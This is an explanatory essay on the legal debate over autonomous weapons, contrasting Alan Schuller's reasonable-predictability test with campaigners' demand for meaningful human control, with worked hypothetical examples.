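# Alan L. Schuller's predictability standard and "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons

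## 2012 to 2016: How human control became the central demand

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Alan L. Schuller, a US Marine Corps lawyer at the Naval War College, argued from 2017 that such a weapon is lawful only if humans can reasonably predict that it will comply with the laws of war. He also argued that no human has to act close to the moment of attack. Campaigners and many governments instead called for "meaningful human control" over attacks, a demand that took shape between 2012 and 2016.

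The definition covers more than the popular name "killer robots" suggests. It follows the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator supervises it and can stop it. This includes the Patriot and Aegis missile defences, which US forces had already used for many years. A missile that locks onto an aircraft the pilot has picked and flies there unaided is only semi-autonomous, because a human chose the target. Campaigners mostly had in mind "fully autonomous weapons", which would choose their targets with no meaningful human involvement. Most states at the time considered these a future technology.

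### The rules of war at issue

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the Protocol, but most of these rules still bind it as customary law.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A weapon that nobody can aim is unlawful in itself, but even an accurate weapon is used unlawfully if the attacker fires it without regard to who is there. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher illustrated the difference with the SCUD missiles that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. The missiles were too inaccurate for any lawful use against a city, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert.

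Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule applies to the harm expected before the attack, so if a commander reasonably expects five civilian deaths and fifteen civilians die, the legal question is whether five would have been excessive. Lawyers have no formula for "excessive" and instead ask what a reasonable commander would have done.

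Article 57 of the Protocol sets out the precautions required in attack. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be disproportionate. The article places several of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and much of the later argument depends on that phrase.

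Article 36 of the Protocol obliges states to review every new weapon and determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers mainly consider the weapon's intended use, because proportionality and precautions depend on the situation. But in *Making the Case* (2016), the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch counted fewer than 30 states known to have a review process, and it knew of none that had disclosed a review rejecting a weapon.

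Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to make the judgments about distinction and proportionality in advance, without knowing exactly what the weapon will find. Nobody in the debate denied that IHL applied, but participants disagreed about how far in advance a person can make these judgments and still be judging the attack itself.

### Article 36 and the case for a ban

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Five months later Article 36, a small British NGO that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase that came to define the campaign, "meaningful human control". The immediate subject of its paper, *Killer Robots* (2013), was British policy. A minister had just promised parliament that weapons would "always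 be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36 thought the two statements were compatible only because nobody had said how much control was enough. It argued that setting some of a mission's parameters could not be enough by itself, since some human always does that.

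Article 36 therefore listed what meaningful control over an individual attack requires. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a given object has been suggested as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of target and context.

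The list rested on a view of law in which proportionality requires a person's moral judgment and has no correct answer that better software might find. On this view, the rules have force because people who could break them choose not to, and a machine built to comply makes no such choice. Unlike the arguments about sensors and programming, this one does not weaken as the technology improves.

The NGO Article 36 conceded that existing law neither explicitly banned fully autonomous weapons nor required human control over each attack. The British government considered existing law sufficient. Article 36 replied that if ministers thought these weapons were already unlawful, they should support a treaty that made this explicit, and if they thought the weapons were lawful, a treaty was even more necessary.

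The paper was timed to coincide with the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 23 April 2013. Article 36 had helped to found the Campaign, a coalition of NGOs. The Campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) called for a treaty against developing, producing or using the weapons, before any army had them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement against Killer Robots* (2017), states took only six months to agree to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's members meet in Geneva, and its protocols restrict particular weapons. One protocol banned blinding lasers in 1995, before they were deployed, and campaigners hoped to repeat that success. Schmitt and Thurnher considered it a poor precedent because lasers that blind temporarily serve the same military purpose, so states had given up very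 little.

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), counts at least nine states that spoke of human control at the first informal CCW meeting of experts in May 2014, and at least 27 a year later. These figures measure how widely the idea had spread more than how many states backed it, since the 27 include Israel, which thought the requirement unnecessary. About a dozen states called human control over weapons necessary.

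Human Rights Watch and IHRC treated a ban on fully autonomous weapons and a requirement of meaningful human control as equivalent. They argued that human control would keep decisions to kill with beings capable of empathy, apply human judgment to distinction and proportionality, and ensure that someone could be punished for an unlawful attack. They also found precedents for the requirement in disarmament law. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that a victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control, and a 1907 convention required unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them.

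Later in 2016 Human Rights Watch answered the objection that human control at the design and deployment stages is enough because the weapons will behave predictably. This objection bears directly on Schuller's later position. Human Rights Watch replied that programmers cannot foresee how the parts of a large program will interact, that a weapon that learns may change after it leaves the factory, and that control is not meaningful if the resulting behaviour is unpredictable. The reply is strong against weapons that are in fact unpredictable. But if engineers could show that a particular weapon was predictable in a particular setting, the reply would no longer apply to that weapon, and the case against it would rest mostly on the moral objection to machines taking life. Human Rights Watch also had an answer for such narrow cases. It recalled that defenders of cluster munitions used to point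 to lawful strikes in empty desert, and that armies then used the munitions in populated areas of Iraq and Lebanon.

### What Roff and Moyes put into the phrase

By 2016 many delegations liked the phrase "meaningful human control", but few could say what it required. The fullest attempt to define it was *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for that April's CCW meeting by Heather Roff, a political scientist at Oxford, and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36. They started from two premises, that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, is not in control.

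Their first element is that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Predictable technology functions as expected within understood parameters. Reliability includes failing gracefully, so that a malfunction does not become a catastrophe. Transparency means that an operator can find out what goals and reasoning the system followed. The second element is accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the context of use.

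The third is timely human action and the capacity for timely intervention. A person must start the process while the information behind the decision is still accurate. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and Roff and Moyes allowed that another system or process could intervene where events move too fast for people, which concedes more than the slogan suggests. The last is accountability. Identifiable people must face consequences for what they start or fail to stop, and the organisations that build and supply the weapon must answer for their part.

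Predictability was therefore part of meaningful human control from early on, and came first in the list. Roff and Moyes treated it as depending on the circumstances of use as well as the machine. The commander has to predict what a given weapon will do in a given place, which becomes harder when the weapon is less transparent, the surroundings are more complex, or the weapon operates over a wider area or for a longer time.

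Roff and Moyes therefore made their most demanding requirement, that humans keep control at the tactical level of war, where commanders decide on particular attacks. Control at the strategic or operational level, such as a general's order for a whole campaign, is not enough. The weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to, and a human must make a separate legal judgment about each attack. Article 57 applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes inferred that its drafters expected people to take precautions for each attack. They also argued that if "attack" comes to mean everything a weapon does over a region in a month, the commander who approves it will know too little about each strike to predict much about the outcome. For the same reason, they thought it insufficient to require that weapons "comply with the law", since new technology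 could stretch the meaning of "attack" until compliance meant very little.

Roff and Moyes's own standard also depends on what counts as a single attack. They admitted that the law does not limit how far apart the targets of one attack may be or how long it may last, and they expected states to set those limits politically. Without such limits, a broad definition of "attack" could weaken the demand for a judgment on each one. The reading of Article 57 is also an inference about what the drafters assumed in the 1970s, when hardly anyone had reason to ask whether a machine might make the decision.

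### The rival positions

The United States had chosen different wording before the Campaign existed. Its 2012 directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the glossary did not define. The Department of Defense mostly specified engineering and procedure. Testing had to ensure that weapons would "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Weapons had to finish an engagement within the time the commander intended, or break it off or ask for human input. Operators needed interfaces they could readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Supervised systems that defended a base or a vehicle against sudden attack could go through ordinary approval, so long as they did not select humans as targets. Most other lethal autonomous weapons needed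 the consent of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before development and again before fielding. The directive thus set up a demanding approval process, but it did not ban these weapons or require a human to judge each attack. The department kept the "appropriate levels" wording when it reissued the directive in 2023.

The difference between "judgment" and "control" was disputed. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), in its commentary *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read the directive's language as an attempt to forestall the argument of *Losing Humanity*, which had appeared two days before the directive. Human Rights Watch and IHRC thought the two phrases aimed at much the same idea, though "control" more clearly implies the power to reverse a machine's decision. Israel, which also preferred "judgment", held that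 people already exercise it when they design, test and deploy a weapon. On that view, the two terms clearly differ in substance.

Schmitt and Thurnher, both of the Naval War College, argued on legal grounds that no new rule was needed. They wrote that *Losing Humanity* had confused the lawfulness of a weapon with the lawfulness of its use. In their view, even a machine that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian can lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert, because no civilians are there. On proportionality, they granted that machines would not soon be able to assess military advantage by themselves. But a human could do it beforehand, for instance by deciding how much civilian harm was acceptable for destroying one tank, and could set that limit low or adjust it as the battle changed. They argued that humans are therefore never really "out of the loop", because they make the subjective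 decisions "earlier in the targeting cycle". An operator who sends an undiscriminating weapon among civilians still commits a war crime.

Human Rights Watch rejected the last step, arguing that proportionality depends on conditions when the weapon strikes and that a decision to deploy is not a decision to attack. The treaty refers to the people who decide upon an attack but does not specify how long beforehand they may do so, so neither side could use it to settle the dispute. But Schmitt and Thurnher also held that the person who launches the weapon must weigh both its capabilities and the surroundings it will meet. An early decision is therefore only as sound as the forecast behind it, and Schuller later made that forecast the legal test.

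In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that the parties to the debate understood human control in two different ways. Some treated it as a guide to following existing rules, by designing and using weapons so that people can obey the law. Others treated it as a new rule alongside distinction and proportionality, so that a weapon able to satisfy every existing rule could still be unlawful if it lacked human control. Some who took this second view held that the law had always contained the rule and had never needed to state it. A year later, Roff and Moyes leaned towards this last view but also wanted states to make the requirement explicit.

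Horowitz and Scharre took no side, but they insisted that a workable definition must fit the way people already fight. ICRAC had asked in 2014 for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting every attack. They replied that commanders have lacked such awareness at least since the catapult, and that even an attack with a thrown rock cannot be aborted. At least 30 countries already had supervised defences that fire without a human approving each target, and few people objected to them. Their own version had three components: operators make informed and conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have made effective control possible. They left open whether humans should exercise control over each attack, through the rules of engagement or through the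 design of the weapon.

The third informal CCW meeting, in April 2016, recommended that states consider a more formal body. By November, fourteen states supported a ban, and Human Rights Watch urged the others to set up the body because it would create an expectation of a result. The treaty's review conference agreed that December to set it up, as UNA-UK's *UK leadership required to control "killer robots"* recorded the following year. The new Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was to begin work in 2017 and decide by consensus, which gave every participating state a veto.

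## 2017 to 2019: Schuller's test of reasonable predictability

In March 2016, a month before the third CCW meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gathered experts on autonomous weapons at Versoix, near Geneva. Schuller outlined an argument there that he developed over the next three years. He thought the line between "automated" and "autonomous" weapons was arbitrary, and he wanted lawyers to stop looking for it and work out which combinations of machine functions would break the law. "Predictability is the key", he wrote in his summary for the ICRC's report of the meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016).

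Schuller had been an artillery officer before he became a military lawyer. When the argument appeared in print, he was associate director of the Naval War College's Stockton Center for the Study of International Law and a fellow of the Georgetown Center on National Security and the Law. His writing came out of a Stockton Center research project on autonomous weapons, though at Versoix he stressed that he spoke for himself and not for the Department of Defense. The main statement of his argument is "At the Crossroads of Control", which the *Harvard National Security Journal* published in 2017. He also wrote a short essay, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Decision to Kill*, for Just Security, a website on national security law. He later tested the argument on imaginary weapons in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019).

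### Who decides when a machine kills

Schuller starts from the claim that machines do not decide anything in the human sense. A soldier who bayonets an enemy carries out his own decision directly. A torpedo or cruise missile puts more distance between the human decision and the death, but the link is still easy to trace. In the Just Security essay, he adds the example of an unmanned submarine that attacks hostile warships after weeks or months without human contact, and that learns along the way to identify targets more accurately. He admits that the link is thin here but denies that the submarine has decided anything. People gave it a goal and some latitude in reaching it.

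Although machines cannot decide anything, Schuller argues that people can "functionally delegate" the decision to kill. They do this when they give a machine so much latitude that they can no longer predict the death and destruction it will cause. The humans have then failed to make a decision that IHL requires of them, so nobody has judged whether the people who die were lawful targets. Schuller holds that the law never permits this, because judging the lawfulness of force in war is by definition a human task.

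The latitude comes from a weapon's authorities and its capabilities. Its authorities are what its software permits it to do, and that software may be anything from fixed rules to a neural network that keeps learning in the field. Its capabilities are physical: the vehicle, the sensors, the munitions and the time it can loiter. Schuller thinks the exact combination of the two matters more than the amount of either. For example, a target-recognition program that keeps learning might be harmless in a missile that flies for two minutes towards a place the pilot has picked, but the same program could be unlawful in an aircraft able to circle a city for a week.

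At Versoix he explained this with the OODA loop, a military model in which a decision-maker observes, orients, decides and acts. Schuller asked which parts of the loop people had surrendered to a computer, while other participants in the debate asked where the human stands in relation to it. If a human describes a target narrowly and the machine then finds and attacks exactly that target, he would say that the human selected it. He therefore considered "select and engage", the usual test of autonomy, a poor guide to legality.

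### What has to be predictable, and how surely

Lawyers can use predictability to tell whether functional delegation has happened. If people can reasonably predict that a weapon will comply with IHL, they control it in the sense that matters to Schuller, however little they interact with it when it fires. If they cannot predict this, the weapon is potentially "unlawfully autonomous".

The Harvard article attaches five principles to this test, which the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, summarises with some impatience at how general they are:

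1. People may never functionally delegate a lethal targeting decision to a computer.
2. People may lawfully control an autonomous weapon through its programming alone.
3. IHL does not require a human to approve lethal action close to the time it happens.
4. A weapon has to be reasonably predictable only in the respects that bear on IHL compliance.
5. Designers can limit a weapon's destructive potential through its physical capabilities as well as its programming.

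Only the ban on delegation can make a weapon unlawful. The next three mainly describe what the law allows developers to do. The last is closer to engineering advice, since a small warhead or a short range limits the damage even when the software fails.

Schuller considered a stricter and a looser standard than "reasonable". He called near-certainty of compliance an "insurmountable goal" because software is complex and battlefields are confused. He thought a looser standard would invite commanders to blame computers for violations. Hua reports that he also thought states would reject any higher standard, and that they already knew reasonableness well from the rest of IHL. But lawyers who judge a commander's estimate of civilian harm can draw on long experience of what bombs and shells do, and nobody had comparable experience of weapons that learn.

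The wording of the test changes between Schuller's texts. At Versoix he wanted people to be reasonably certain that the system will comply with IHL. In 2019 he wrote of predicting whether people can employ it in accordance with IHL, which is closer to the question in an ordinary weapons review. Almost any weapon passes the 2019 version, because someone could nearly always use it lawfully in an empty stretch of desert or sea. The Versoix version requires a new prediction for each place and mission. The Just Security essay adds that a weapon that is not reasonably predictable is indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful in itself, like a weapon that nobody can aim.

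### The mine and the swarm

Roff and Moyes had asked for timely human action in every attack. Schuller rejects any general rule requiring temporally proximate human input, meaning human action or approval close in time to the use of force. He gives a legal and a military reason in the Just Security essay.

The legal reason is that IHL contains no such rule, and his example is the anti-tank mine. A soldier buries it and leaves, and it may explode under a vehicle long afterwards. Nobody approves the explosion at the time, yet lawyers do not regard anti-tank mines as inherently indiscriminate. Schuller adds that a mine that could learn to recognise military vehicles better might be more lawful than the present kind. The test is whether people can predict the target or class of targets that the weapon will attack.

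The mine example refutes the claim that the law always requires human involvement close to the moment of attack, but it is weaker support for machines that move. A mine stays where the soldier put it and reacts to one kind of event, so the soldier can predict a good deal about its victims from its location alone. States have also limited the time between the human decision and the attack when that gap worried them, as they did in 1907 for drifting sea mines. Schuller could fairly answer that they needed a special treaty because the general law had no such limit.

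His military reason is speed. China, he wrote, was allegedly developing unmanned systems that could attack an American aircraft carrier and its escorts in swarms. If the commander had to approve force against each incoming craft, "the battle may be over before it has begun". This is a good argument against requiring approval for each target, but not against having a person switch the defence on when the swarm appears, watch it work and switch it off again, as crews already did with supervised missile defences. Speed is not the main justification for a weapon that needs no human contact for weeks, so Schuller had to look for others.

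### The submarine hunter

In 2019 Schuller worked through a detailed example of such a weapon, an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines during a war between states. Its software combines intercepted signals, the sound a contact makes and the way it manoeuvres, rules out sea life and friendly vessels, and calculates a percentage certainty that the contact is an enemy submarine. The weapon attacks if this percentage is above a cutoff that humans set beforehand, unless a fixed rule stops it, for instance because the enemy is in a harbour or close to an unidentified vessel.

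Schuller considers the objection that a human should be on board, or at least in contact, to correct mistakes. He replies that people and radio links would remove most of the weapon's advantages. Crews make noise, need air, cannot survive as deep as a machine can, and must eventually come up for supplies. A submarine that never has to communicate is also quieter than one that does. He also thinks the law is easier to satisfy underwater than on land, because very few civilians are at the depths where military submarines operate, and whether a contact is an enemy submarine is a yes-or-no question of fact. Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons in similar settings. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC described autonomous weapons already in use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians were absent and often under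 human supervision, but it warned that the constraints on where and against what they may be used were loosening.

Schuller gives no figures for the submarine's accuracy. An invented example illustrates how much depends on where it hunts. Suppose that at the chosen cutoff it attacks 95% of the enemy submarines it meets, and wrongly attacks 1% of all other contacts. In one patrol area it meets 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are enemies. It attacks 19 of them, and also about 10 of the other 980. Only about 66% of its attacks therefore hit an enemy. In a second area 200 of the 1,000 contacts are enemies. There it attacks 190 of them and 8 of the other 800, and about 96% of its attacks hit an enemy. In general, if *p* is the share of contacts that are enemies, the share of attacks that hit enemies is

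0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

A lawyer might well find the same machine predictable enough in the area where 96% of its attacks are correct, but object to using it where one attack in three strikes the wrong object. Schuller set no threshold for deciding this. He wrote that the standard should lie somewhere between human performance and perfection, and that policymakers and lawyers would have to agree on it. It is also unclear which measure they should use, because the number of wrong attacks is nearly the same in the two areas, about ten and eight. The ten attacks on whales and wrecks would harm no civilians, but the eight on submarines of neutral states could widen the war. Several years later, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2023), still described the limits that IHL places on autonomous weapons as a matter of debate.

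The cutoff that humans set in advance does not solve this by itself, because the percentage the software reports depends on how common enemies were in the data engineers used to tune it. Software tuned for the second area would report 96% certainty for a typical alarm in either area, although the true figure in the first is 66%. With a cutoff of 90%, it would attack in both. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency had told the Versoix meeting more generally that every autonomous system relies on some model of its surroundings, and that its response is by definition unpredictable once it leaves the conditions the model covers.

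The owners could raise the cutoff. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 80% of enemy submarines but wrongly attacks just 0.1% of other contacts. In the first area, the weapon would then make 16 correct attacks and about one mistaken one, so 94% of its attacks would hit an enemy. It would also let four enemy submarines escape instead of one. Making compliance more predictable reduces military effectiveness somewhat, and a navy might accept that reduction for the submarine hunter.

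### Surrender Bot

Schuller's other imaginary weapon, "Surrender Bot", is much harder to make lawful. IHL forbids weapons that by their nature cause combatants unnecessary suffering, and it forbids using lawful weapons with the intent to cause such suffering. Surrender Bot is a robot that enters enemy-held buildings ahead of the infantry, carrying a laser that cuts through body armour. Its owners want to win while killing as few enemy soldiers as possible, partly to make reconciliation easier after the war, so the robot learns which uses of the laser make the enemy surrender, first in a laboratory and then on the battlefield. The operators do not know whom it will target or where on the body it will aim.

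The weapon works very well. It sometimes cuts off a soldier's legs and sometimes kills with a shot to the forehead. It usually kills leaders first. It may wound a man deliberately so that his screams persuade the others to surrender. Fixed rules prevent it from attacking anyone who has surrendered or is already wounded.

Schuller asks how anyone could program such a robot to avoid unnecessary suffering, leaving aside whether the robot would be unlawful by its nature. In his view, software needs goals that people can express in numbers. A machine that can recognise civilians could be given the goal "do not kill more than five civilians", but not "do the right thing". Avoiding unnecessary suffering is more like the second goal, since even soldiers and lawyers disagree about simple cases. Twisting a bayonet causes more pain but also makes the wound more likely to kill, which the law allows while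 the enemy is still fighting. Artillery crews may mix white phosphorus with high explosive because the mixture destroys fuel depots efficiently, but the phosphorus also horribly burns any soldiers nearby.

Programmers could write a rule against each cruelty they think of, but the robot could still do anything they forgot to prohibit. Schuller writes that machines have no common sense, decency or sympathy to make such acts less likely. Given wide discretion, the robot might learn to shoot the weapons out of soldiers' hands, which would be ideal, or to slice pieces off their bodies. Programmers could instead allow it only to kill instantly or to wait. That would avoid most of the legal question but defeat the purpose of sparing enemy lives, and a robot that waited whenever it was in doubt would not survive long in combat. He concludes that AI will be poorly suited to judging suffering for the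 foreseeable future.

Unpredictability is only part of what is wrong with Surrender Bot. Engineers could build a version that always aims at the legs, which would make its behaviour predictable, but lawyers would still disagree about whether the suffering was necessary. To predict compliance, people need a forecast of the weapon's behaviour and an agreed standard to compare it with, and they have no such standard for unnecessary suffering. Schuller's remark about decency and sympathy comes close to the NGO Article 36's view that the laws of war depend on people who choose to obey them, but he applies it to one task, not to autonomous weapons in general.

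Part of Schuller's argument is out of date. He based his claim about numerical goals on interviews with machine-learning experts at OpenAI in January 2018. Language models now accept instructions in ordinary words, so designers can give a machine a standard that nobody has reduced to a number. Reviewers would still have to measure how often the machine applied that standard correctly, which they cannot do in cases where they disagree about the correct answer.

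### Compliance and behaviour

Schuller concedes that his test threatens the main reason for wanting learning weapons, which is that they can do things no enemy expects, faster than any human. He writes in the 2019 article that using them only where the goals are easy to quantify may "negate their military advantage". A system bounded tightly enough to be highly predictable is not much more useful than older weapons. He therefore found it unsatisfying simply to keep AI out of difficult settings.

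Schuller's answer is that only behaviour bearing on IHL compliance has to be predictable. The submarine hunter, for example, could learn what depth to keep, when to turn evasively and how to stalk, and its choices could surprise its own navy, as long as it still identified targets reliably and followed its fixed rules. Surrender Bot's behaviour cannot be separated in this way, because the robot is useful for finding unexpected ways to hurt people, and the law regulates how it hurts them. The principle therefore preserves a weapon's military value only where engineers can keep the surprising behaviour separate from the choice of whom to attack and how.

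Even in the submarine, the two are harder to separate than they look. Schuller warned at Versoix that a function with no bearing on IHL by itself may have one when combined with others, and navigation is probably such a function. Suppose the submarine learns that it survives longer in waters crowded with other traffic. Its targeting software has not changed, but a far smaller share of its contacts are now enemies, as in the first patrol area above, so a much larger share of its attacks hit the wrong targets. Its owners could prevent this by confining it to a fixed area, but that would make it easier for the enemy to find.

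Learning in the field raises a similar difficulty, because tests before deployment measure the software as it was on the day of the test. Schuller did not rule out weapons that continue to learn, and both the submarine in the Just Security essay and the improved mine are examples. He assumed that learning would make their identification more accurate, but someone would have to establish that before relying on it. The Harvard article acknowledged, as Hua notes, that preparing a learning system for every eventuality could take "impossibly" large amounts of data, even in fairly stable surroundings. In the Just Security essay, Schuller left much of this to future work. He wanted computer scientists to help lawyers describe how people might accidentally delegate the decision to kill, and to find technical ways to keep a weapon's authorities and capabilities within bounds.

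## 2019 to 2026: Where the two standards diverge, and the criticisms of each

A weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee fails the standards of both reasonable predictability and meaningful human control. The two standards can lead to different conclusions about weapons whose behaviour people can foresee fairly well. Three examples show the premises behind this difference.

### Three weapons

The first is an unmanned submarine like Schuller's, which hunts for weeks without human contact. Schuller would allow it if tests had shown that it identifies targets reliably in its patrol area, because he thinks people can make the legal judgment for all its attacks beforehand. Roff and Moyes would not allow it, because they read Article 57 as requiring a separate human judgment about every attack.

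Recent legal writing leaves this open. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats distinction, proportionality and precautions as duties that apply to each attack, but also accepts that a military system may act out of contact and faster than a commander can intervene. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, offers a possible way to reconcile the two. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and Wood argues that only people can act, while a machine executes a process that a person started, much as a shell follows the path the gun gave it. On this view, the person who deploys the weapon is the attacker.

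But then a month's patrol might count as a single attack, which is what Roff and Moyes feared. For example, over a month a land weapon might destroy nine tanks in nine strikes without harming any civilians, then destroy a lorry in a tenth strike that kills thirty. Thirty civilian deaths might not be excessive for nine tanks and a lorry, but they would be for the lorry alone. Schuller's test avoids this result only if people have to predict compliance for each strike, which requires them to know a good deal about its circumstances.

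The second weapon is opaque, and a human approves every strike. It is not strictly autonomous, because it cannot attack without that approval, but it still fails Roff and Moyes's standard if the person approves whatever the computer suggests without understanding why. The approval neither satisfies nor violates Schuller's standard, which depends on whether the weapon will predictably comply. If long testing shows that the computer's suggestions are nearly always correct, Schuller could accept the weapon. Roff and Moyes would still want the operator to be able to find out what reasoning the system followed, because they think good results alone are not enough for control.

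The third weapon predictably targets people, for example a gun that reliably recognises enemy uniforms along a closed front line. Schuller's test permits it if people can also predict that it will spare soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard's IHRC, calls for a treaty banning all autonomous weapons that target people, and a separate ban on those that operate without meaningful human control. The first ban, based mainly on human dignity, would prohibit this gun even if it met the standard of meaningful human control. None of Roff and Moyes's elements of control excludes human targets.

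There is also a practical dispute about this weapon. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) stresses that the duty to verify targets also protects anyone who is unconscious, wounded and defenceless, or clearly surrendering. Wood replies that soldiers have to express surrender clearly, and that machines can recognise raised hands and dropped weapons. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, and a pilot often cannot tell which wounded soldiers are still able to fight. The comparison with a pilot is less convincing for a robot that gets as close as an infantryman. If poor sensors lowered the legal standard, an army could reduce its duties by buying cheaper robots, so the duty to take care in choosing means of attack would have to prevent this.

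### Hua's comparison

Hua treats Schuller's test as a version of meaningful human control that replaces supervision with prediction, and prefers it to two other versions. The comparison starts from the duty in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians. The law says little about what this duty involves, and Hua finds it far from clear that the duty requires any minimum of human control over a weapon that learns. Hua therefore considers the best version of control to be the one that spares the most civilians.

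Hua finds Roff and Moyes too restrictive by that measure. Armies set objectives, develop targets, assign forces and assess results in separate steps, with delays between them. A learning weapon could revise its plans continuously as events changed, and waiting for human approval might make its decisions worse.

In 2017, the law professor Peter Margulies proposed a more flexible standard, "dynamic diligence". It requires that the weapon be able to request human review in riskier settings, such as cities with civilians present, and that humans be able to override it at any time. Margulies called it "an empirical question" whether human input protects civilians or endangers them, since human anger, fear and faulty reasoning also cause mistakes. Hua agrees but thinks Margulies should therefore have allowed weapons that nobody can override.

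In Hua's example, a weapon plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. A supervisor switches the strike to target Y, which seems intuitively more lawful because the situation resembles a familiar pattern, but the supervisor misses how it differs. The article as printed says that Y causes fewer than ten casualties, which would make the override an improvement, so the argument works only if Y causes more than ten.

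With that correction the case is possible, but it depends on knowing beforehand that the machine chooses better. Suppose a supervisor corrects half of the machine's wrong choices and spoils 3% of its right ones. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, the override raises the share of wrong strikes from 2% to about 3.9%, as Hua fears. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, the override lowers the share to about 12.4%. In general, if *e* is the machine's error rate, *h* the share of wrong choices the supervisor corrects and *f* the share of right choices the supervisor spoils, an override helps when

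*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

With these invented figures, the override helps whenever the machine's error rate is above about 5.7%. An army would need to know the error rate where it was fighting before it could safely remove the override. But an override is most valuable when the army's estimate of that rate is wrong, perhaps because the weapon has kept learning or the enemy has begun to use decoys.

Hua's example of superior machine judgment is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and found moves that human players would not have considered. Anyone could confirm that it played better, because Go has fixed rules and every game has a winner. A choice between targets can't be checked this way, because after a strike on X, nobody finds out how many people would have died if Y had been struck instead.

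Hua's supervisor picks a new target, but an army could take a middle course and give supervisors only the power to stop an attack. Outside missile defence, stopping an attack would usually mean forgoing military success rather than losing civilian lives. This power would also let people carry out their duty under Article 57 to call off an attack that turns out to be disproportionate.

Hua mainly criticizes Schuller for giving developers little practical guidance and for considering only how the weapon interacts with the battlefield, not with its operator. Operators may show automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong, and a sophisticated and inscrutable weapon probably makes this worse. Operators may also show what Hua calls "reverse automation bias" and interfere with a correct decision because it looks strange. Hua therefore wants developers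 to test weapons with different operators in each battlefield scenario. This is a sound addition to Schuller's test, and it matters most for opaque weapons that require human approval, because their compliance depends on the approver as much as on the software.

Hua would also raise the standard from reasonable to "optimal" predictability where feasible, with reasonable predictability as the minimum. A soldier under fire cannot search for the option most likely to comply with the law, but a program that already searches for the best option could easily include compliance in its search. Hua bases the higher standard on military necessity, which prohibits harm beyond what is needed to weaken the enemy.

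A weapon that only maximised its chance of compliance would never fire, so someone has to decide how much military advantage to give up for a given gain in compliance, as with the cutoff on the submarine hunter. The word "optimal" does not specify that trade-off. The proposal works best when several targets offer a similar advantage, because Article 57 already requires attackers to choose the one that endangers civilians least.

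### Dignity, judgment and responsibility

It is unclear whether Schuller and the campaigners ever answered each other in print. Human Rights Watch replied to the argument about control at the design stage in 2016, before Schuller published his main article. Its later objections are to autonomous weapons in general, though several also apply to his test.

The most basic criticism concerns dignity. Human Rights Watch holds that this objection would stand even if the weapons made no errors, because respect for a person depends on how someone reaches the decision to kill. Whoever makes that decision must understand the value of a life. Machines lack that understanding and compassion, it argues, and their developers reduce people to data points long before anyone is in danger. Better prediction would not answer this objection. Some philosophers who see a case for the weapons share the concern.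 In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) considers the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings stronger than critics had acknowledged, but still thinks such targeting fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

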